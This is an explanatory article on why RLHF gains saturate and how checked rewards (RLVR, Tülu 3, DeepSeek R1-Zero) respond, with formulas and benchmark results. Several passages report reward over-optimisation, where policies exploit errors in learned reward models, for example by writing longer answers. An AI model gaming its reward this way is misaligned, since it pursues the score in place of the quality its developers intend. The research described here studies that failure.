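# Scaling reinforcement learning for language models after RLHF was found to saturate

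## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what it means for it to scale

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, grading the outcome with some rule, and adjusting the system so that actions with good grades become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following an instruction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, narrows the gap by training the model towards answers that people prefer. The model in training is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *base model* is the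 same model before reinforcement learning begins, and a *rollout* is one complete response sampled during training.

Reinforcement learning used to be a small last step in training a language model. Nathan Lambert (2026) estimated in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 5% as much processor time as pretraining. For Beam, a model that Reflection AI introduced in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as much as pretraining. Processor time somewhat overstates reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of that time goes to generating text, which uses the chips less fully. Researchers disagree about whether adding more reinforcement learning keeps making models more capable. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that the returns from RLHF diminish quickly,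 and researchers have since variously blamed the reward, the training recipe, the base model and the small amount of information in each reward.

### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later work follows. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors to label data.

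The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers with the ordinary next-token objective.

Then come comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, which is a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, the reward, in place of a next token. The link between that number and a human choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. (A Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences derives the Elo ratings of chess from the same model.) It gives the probability that a person prefers one response to another:

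$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w) - r_\psi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $r_\psi(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$, with $\psi$ standing for the reward model's parameters. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean an even chance; a lead of 1 means 73%, a lead of 2 means 88%. Training picks the parameters that minimise

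$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{C}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w) - r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of comparisons $\mathcal{C}$. A lead of 2 for the response that the labeller did prefer costs 0.13; the same lead for the wrong response costs 2.13. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward has no absolute meaning, and one could add 100 to every score without changing the loss.

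Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. In tests that held out one group of labellers at a time, they predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

Policy training is the last step, and it uses no new human labels. The policy answers prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, the model that came out of this work), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

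$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\psi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this objective, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. For example, a response that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference has about $3\beta$ subtracted from its reward.

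The penalty exists because the reward model learned from a certain kind of response, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that kind. It is less clear how much the penalty helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it improved true quality no more than stopping training early would have, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many later projects on reasoning turn the penalty off entirely.

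### From a score to an update

The reward model grades a whole response, while training has to change the probabilities of single tokens. No derivative runs from the score back to the parameters, because sampling a token is a discrete choice. Policy-gradient methods get round the difficulty with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

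The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Because the identity uses the reward's value but not its derivative, the reward can be computed by a program that runs unit tests as well as by a neural network.

Raw rewards are a noisy signal, however. If two responses score 10 and 11, the formula raises the probability of both, the second slightly more. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the score the policy usually gets on the prompt, turns the scores into −0.5 and +0.5. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because a constant times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*, written $A$. Most algorithms in use differ in how they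 estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each step.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, devised for robotics and games, is the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used. Generating rollouts is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and repeated steps can carry it much too far. PPO therefore tracks, for each token $a_t$ in its context $s_t$ (the prompt and the tokens so far), the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ of its new probability to its old one, and maximises

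$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function holds the ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1, and a common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the token's advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the new probability passes 0.12, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.08. When an update has moved a probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the gradient active. For example, if the token with positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the full gradient still pushes the probability back up. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82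 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

PPO takes its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from each token onwards. For language models this is a burden. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and since the score usually arrives only at the last token, accurate predictions for all the earlier ones are hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts (64 in that work), and the group supplies its own baseline:

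$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, and PPO's clipped objective uses these advantages to update the policy. Any KL penalty enters the loss as a separate term.

If four rollouts on a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means a correct final answer and 0 a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong ones, including any sound steps they contain.

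Now suppose that all four answers are right. The mean reward is 1, so every difference from it is 0, and so is the standard deviation. The formula then gives 0/0, but implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025), a maths-solving agent, add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The reward therefore contributes no gradient. The same happens when all four are wrong. Any KL term still acts, but it can only pull the policy back towards the reference model.

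Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. A single correct rollout among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, while a correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 when half the group is correct. Some researchers drop the division because of this uneven weighting, but Lambert points out that doing so weakens the signal from hard problems, where one success in many attempts may be the most useful thing in the batch.

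### Checked rewards and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the response matches a known answer or passes a test. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, gave a fixed reward to responses that passed the check and 0 to all others.

A check also makes it easy to measure what a policy can do. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that it solves in one attempt; *pass@k* is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The two can lie far apart. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Drawing just $k$ samples per problem would give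 a noisy figure, so they drew a larger number $n$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged over problems the quantity

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked at random from the $n$, all fail. For the four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, pass@1 is 1/2 and pass@2 is 5/6. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a model tuned for one measure can score poorly on the other.

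Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ samples is correct, but somebody still has to find the correct one. In *best-of-N*, the policy writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-N would match pass@k if the judge were perfect, but with a weaker judge it can do much worse. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when unit tests were used to choose the answer, but only 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Because best-of-N doesn't change the policy's parameters, researchers also use it to evaluate reward models separately from the training that relies on them.

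### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates performance to resources. The model case is pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that test loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, so long as nothing else is the bottleneck. In its general form the law reads

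$$L(X) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{X_0}{X}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $X$ is the resource, $X_0$ a fitted constant, $\alpha$ the exponent that sets the rate of return, and $L_\infty$ a floor that no amount of $X$ gets below. The 2020 version had no floor; as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, later studies added one because it fits better. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the part of the loss above the floor is a straight line.

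The exponents are small. Chen and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.13 with no floor for Codex, so a model ten times larger has a 26% lower loss, and halving the loss takes a model about 200 times larger. Pretraining therefore has steeply diminishing returns too. It was attractive because the returns diminish at a steady rate, which lets a developer forecast how much the next tenfold increase will lower the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that slopes differ between experimental regimes and that such a law is a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

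RLHF is therefore criticized because its gains shrink to almost nothing while compute is still growing, not merely because its returns diminish. The comparison with pretraining is also imperfect. Accuracy on a test cannot exceed 100%, and later work on reinforcement learning fits an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, written $A$. There is also no single resource to plot on the horizontal axis. Extra compute can go into more prompts, more rollouts per prompt, longer rollouts, a larger policy or a larger reward model, and a method may improve a lot with one of these and hardly at all with another.

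### Three meanings of saturation

In its plain sense, saturation means that performance on held-out tasks (tasks not used in training) stops improving much as compute or data grows. People also use the word for two other phenomena, which can cause this plateau but can also occur without it.

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Human labels are too expensive for measuring this closely, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$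 and $b$ are fitted constants. Hou and colleagues found a milder form, in which training reward rose steadily while scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench, tests of mathematics and programming, plateaued.

More human data raises the point at which RLHF saturates, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, optimising harder does not increase the achievable gain. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a tenth.

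The other phenomenon concerns single prompts. When the policy always solves a prompt, every rollout gets the same reward, and GRPO gets no learning signal from them. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, and the rollouts are independent, then all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of 16, that is 19% when $p$ is 0.9 and 85% when $p$ is 0.99. As the policy improves on a fixed set of prompts, more and more of the compute therefore goes into rollouts that provide no signal. This can happen even when the reward is perfectly accurate, and harder prompts will restore the signal.

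When held-out scores stop rising, the training reward gives some evidence about why. If it is still climbing, either the reward no longer tracks what the test measures or the policy has overfitted to its training prompts. A training reward near its maximum suggests that the policy has little left to learn from those prompts. A reward that levels off well below the maximum is the hardest to interpret, because the algorithm may be failing to use an available signal, or the policy may never solve the remaining prompts.

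## The evidence that RLHF saturates

In 2024 OpenAI showed with o1, a model trained to reason at length, that more reinforcement learning could keep improving a language model's reasoning, but it did not disclose the method. Hou and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, investigated whether ordinary RLHF would produce similar gains with enough data and compute. They trained more than 20 models and concluded that RLHF in its current form would not. They tried several ways of using extra compute, some of which helped noticeably more than others.

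### How the experiment worked

Most runs started from GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion (9B) parameters, which the team first put through supervised fine-tuning. To test the effect of model size, they also used models with about 32B and 200B parameters.

Their reward model was a hybrid. On chat data it learned from pairs of responses, with the Bradley–Terry loss. In mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, the same network learned to predict correctness from single responses. With $z=1$ for a correct response and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the full loss is

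$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\log r_\psi(x,y) + (1-z)\log\big(1-r_\psi(x,y)\big)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\psi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the loss on preference pairs. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the response is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. About 40% of the data was chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. So even on a maths problem with a known answer, the policy's reward was a neural network's estimate of correctness.

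The team trained policies with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO was less stable, so they multiplied negative rewards by a constant below 1, which meant that updates discouraged bad responses less strongly than they encouraged good ones. They tested the policies on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and AlignBench (open-ended answers in Chinese, with the mathematics and reasoning categories removed).

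### What extra compute bought

For the 9B policy with PPO, the scores in per cent were:

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
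| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

Of these runs, the one that used the most compute gained 2.9 points on average. This understates the effect on reasoning because the average includes MMLU, which depends mostly on what a model learned in pretraining, and PPO slightly lowered the MMLU score. The average gain on the other four tests was about 4 points.

Using a larger reward model helped more than sampling more responses. With four responses per prompt, replacing the 9B reward model with the 32B one added 1.2 points, while keeping the 9B model and quadrupling the responses added 0.7. With the 32B model, quadrupling the responses added 0.1, a difference too small to be meaningful in a table without error bars.

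Hou and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt. They recommend 4 or 8, because most of the improvement came between 1 and 4, and MATH and LiveCodeBench in particular gained little between 8 and 16. This is partly because they enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of responses, so every run took the same number of gradient steps and the extra responses could only make each step less noisy. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 1 response to 4 halves it, and going from 4 to 16 removes only another quarter of the original error.

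Adding prompts increases the number of training steps. The team collected more than 200,000 prompts and trained at a constant learning rate. Most of the improvement on MATH and LiveCodeBench came early in the run, although the training reward kept rising throughout. This is the study's closest result to saturation in the ordinary sense.

The researchers were more worried that larger policies gained less from RLHF. Training against the 32B reward model improved the 9B policy by 4.4 points and the 200B policy by only 1.9, averaged over MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200B parameters, so using a reward model much smaller than the policy does not fully explain the problem.

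On open-ended chat, however, the 9B reward model produced clearly better AlignBench scores than the 32B one, and scores fell when the team sampled 16 responses per prompt. They suspect that the larger reward model overfits the noise in human preferences. The smaller model's advantage may be specific to their data, since *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models from 7B to 72B parameters and got its best results on the chat test ArenaHard with the largest. Policies trained against its 7B model raised their scores by writing longer answers.

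The reward model itself had not saturated. Hou and colleagues trained it on 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, and found that best-of-N accuracy kept rising as they added data. New questions helped more than further solutions to old ones. They also tried *process supervision*, in which the reward model learns to grade every step of a solution. They labelled each step automatically by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and recording how often it reached the right answer. Picking the best of 64 responses with such a reward model beat ordinary outcome supervision on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They had no step labels for science and programming, and the results were mixed. The 9B process model did better on LiveCodeBench and worse on GPQA, and the 32B one did the reverse. They therefore used only outcome rewards to train policies, and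 did not test whether step-by-step rewards would have scaled better.

### Two suspected causes

Hou and colleagues suggest that RLHF stops scaling because of errors in the learned reward or weaknesses in current policy optimisation, and they call for reinforcement learning methods that scale better.

Their evidence that the optimisation is at fault is a comparison with best-of-N. Letting the reward model choose among $N$ responses raised reasoning scores much more than training with $N$ responses per prompt did. The reward model evidently scored good answers highly, but training failed to make the policy produce them. The comparison favours best-of-N, which gets $N$ attempts at each test question while the trained policy gets one. The choice of algorithm also made little difference. With the 32B reward model and 16 responses, GRPO averaged 53.9 and PPO 53.6, although GRPO moved the policy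 further from its starting point and made its responses longer. If the optimisation is to blame, the weakness is probably in something the two algorithms share.

Reward error would explain why the training reward kept rising while test scores did not, and why a larger reward model helped on reasoning. The paper leans towards this cause in its discussion. Gao and colleagues had published a quantitative theory of it two years earlier.

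### How over-optimisation works

The gold reward model in Gao's experiment was the 6B model that Ouyang and colleagues had built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, against which they optimised a 1.2B policy. Besides the curve for reinforcement learning they fitted one for best-of-N, with $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence:

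$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how much real quality each unit of movement adds, and $b$ measures how quickly that gain decays. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it still held when they extended the experiment to $N=60{,}000$.

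A little calculus shows what the second curve implies. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold score is $R^* = b\,d^*$. Measured against the peak, the curve has no free constants left:

$$\frac{R_{\text{RL}}(d)}{R^*} = x\,(1-\log x), \qquad x = \frac{d}{d^*}$$

A quarter of the way to the peak, a policy has 60% of its maximum gain, and halfway there it has 85%. At twice the peak distance the gain has fallen to 61% of the maximum, and at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance the policy is no better than when it started. In these experiments the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the number of steps. The first half of the steps to the peak therefore brings most of the improvement, and a long, nearly flat stretch follows. The benchmark curves of Hou and colleagues look like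 this flat stretch, with marginal gains and no clear decline. If the same mechanism was at work, their policies had not gone far past the peak.

A larger proxy reward model delays and raises the peak in gold score. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that $a$ stayed about the same whatever the proxy's size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect because it appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak. In an invented example with $a=1$, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1, and the policy can move about five times as far in KL divergence before reaching it.

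Gao's team discuss two kinds of error in the reward model, only one of which can explain why the true score falls. The kind that can't is random noise, where the proxy reward equals the true reward plus noise. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly means picking those whose scores were raised by chance. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of real improvement on average. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this return never turns negative, so more optimisation always helps a little.

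The score falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, which does little harm until the policy produces answers much longer than any in the data. The team attribute most of $b$ to this loss of accuracy. They think larger reward models have a smaller $b$ because they stay accurate over a wider range of responses.

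No human judged the responses in this work, which is its main weakness, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found the same rise and fall with human labellers. Light optimisation against a reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7B reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so dropping the separate reward model does not solve the problem.

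Fresh labels are the obvious remedy. Imagine that a developer splits the training into $k$ rounds, collects new comparisons after each, and trains a new reward model on them. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances add up, each round covers $d/k$, and the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term, the benefit of iterating, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and they expect it to stop holding when the rounds become very short.

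### How much a set of comparisons can support

The 2022 work varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same data four times brought no benefit, whereas four times as much new data helped considerably.

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived in September 2026, for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, relates the achievable gain to the amount of data directly. They treat alignment as a selection problem. In their model every possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses admissible. However cleverly the policy uses the comparisons, its expected gain in true reward is then at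 most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first half of the proof limits the gain by how far the policy moves. A standard inequality from information theory says that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and choosing the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second half limits the gain by the information in the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of draws from a normal distribution grows slowly with the number of draws. The highest of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the highest of 10,000 is 3.9 above it, so a hundred times more candidates raise the result by about half.

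Gao's earlier law describes what happens to a policy as it moves away from its starting point under a given reward model. The new bound gives the most that a given amount of preference data can support. It also suggests that the KL budget $K$, which sets how far to train, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing $K$ by only about 2.3.

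To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6B to 4B parameters on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they generated up to 8,192 candidate responses per prompt, selected the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded the peak gold score across different numbers of candidates. For the 0.6B proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and only the results for the larger proxies distinguished it from the curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$. Both curves flatten severely, so the distinction hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to buy more labels.

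The experiments used best-of-N and reweighting of a fixed pool of responses, with no policy training or human preferences. The proof also assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about the rewards. But pretraining gives a reward model some information about good answers before it is trained on any comparisons, and the correctness labels that Hou and colleagues used aren't comparisons. The bound therefore doesn't rule out larger gains from better reward models or other kinds of labels. It does make it unlikely that just collecting more comparisons of the usual kind would raise the plateau much.

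### Do larger policies really benefit less?

Over-optimisation does not readily explain why larger policies gain less from RLHF. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6B-parameter policy started higher and gained less than a 1.2B one. But both policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy had less to gain from the reward model, but it did not exploit the reward model's errors any more than the smaller one did.

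The simplest explanation for the 200B policy's smaller gain is that it already answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to improve on. A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't fully explain the difference. Before training, the 9B policy averaged 32.3% on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. For a gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71%. That seems too high, because *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, scored 76.6% on MATH-500 and only 53.6% on GPQA. Still, the questions that a strong model gets wrong are harder than those that a weak one gets wrong, so the 200B policy may have been likely to remove a smaller share of its errors anyway.

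The experiment has other limits. Hou and colleagues kept the training strategy fixed as the policy grew, and settings that suit a 9B model may not suit a 200B one. They also used only one model family. Later results on size are mixed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a 4B model gained no more from reinforcement learning than a 1B one. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that emphasising maths and coding early in training helped large models as well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the effect of policy size depends on the kind of judge.

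Perhaps the most important limit is the learned reward, which was unnecessary for mathematics because the answers were known. In January 2025, a month after the RLHF study, the same first author and several of the same colleagues published *T1*, which replaced the learned reward with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 64 responses sampled per prompt, a 14B model trained this way kept improving beyond the range where the earlier gains had levelled off. On GPQA, a science test outside the training data, the model gained more than 6 points with 64 responses per prompt and about 3 points with 4.

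The gain from reinforcement learning also no longer halved as the policy grew. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, reinforcement learning raised GLM-4-9B from 4.1% to 9.2%, Qwen2.5-14B from 10.3% to 30.5%, and Qwen2.5-32B from 24.9% to 50.6%. These results are not strictly comparable, because the smallest model comes from a different family and the largest was allowed longer responses. On MATH-500, the 14B model gained slightly more than the 32B one (10.2 points against 9.0).

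However, the team changed much more than the reward. It also fine-tuned each model on solutions that include mistakes and corrections, sampled at a higher temperature, added a bonus for varied output, updated the reference model to follow the policy, and kept only prompts that were hard but not impossible. The new method also improved GLM-4-9B much less than the Qwen models. GLM-4-9B gained 5.6 points on MATH-500, hardly more than the 5.1 points that the 9B GLM policy had gained on MATH with the learned 32B reward model and 16 responses. The two runs began from different fine-tuned versions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes the base model a possible cause of the saturation, along with the reward and the optimisation.

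## The view that rewards should be checked, not learned

If errors in the learned reward make RLHF saturate, the most direct remedy is to stop learning the reward. RLVR does this for mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The check needs no human comparisons, and it avoids what Gao and colleagues saw as the main cause of over-optimisation, because its accuracy doesn't fall as the policy moves away from its starting point. A reward model trained on short solutions may misjudge a 10,000-token one, but a program that checks whether the final answer is 12 works equally well at either length.

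### An open recipe

Researchers had already trained models on checked answers to improve their mathematics. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a stage in an openly published recipe for general-purpose models. They first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models with supervised fine-tuning, then with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For RLVR, they collected 29,946 prompts. About half came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. They updated the policy with PPO, giving each correct response a reward of 10.

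The gains were modest. The 8B model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while its average over all benchmarks rose by 0.4 points. The 70B model gained 0.7 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%. The 405B model gained 7.4 points on MATH. Unlike in the RLHF study, the gains did not shrink steadily with model size, but the runs are hard to compare because the 70B model was trained with a lower learning rate and barely moved from its starting point.

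Two smaller experiments are more informative about saturation. When the team added a reward model's score to the check on GSM8K, the results were worse than with the check alone. When they weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell, so an accurate check on school maths does not protect the skills it doesn't test.

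### R1-Zero, step by step

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried the idea on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes two models, and a revised account appeared in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, September 2025). The first model, R1-Zero, is the purer test of checked rewards.

Its base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671B parameters and uses 37B of them per token. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of solving problems would limit the approaches the model tried. They used a fixed template to prompt the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another.

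The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, neither of which graded the reasoning. The accuracy reward was computed by comparing the final answer to a reference or, for programming problems, by running the code on test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to use the tags.

DeepSeek left out learned reward models because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would have taken more compute and complicated the process. The team had also tried models that grade each step of a solution, which were good at picking the best of several responses, but in training their benefits did not justify the extra computation. Hou and colleagues had likewise found that their reward model was more useful for choosing among responses than for training the policy.

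The team trained R1-Zero with GRPO, using 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question, and a KL coefficient of only 0.001. Every 400 steps, they replaced the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty slowed the policy's change without limiting how far it could move from the starting model. Training ran for 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million rollouts.

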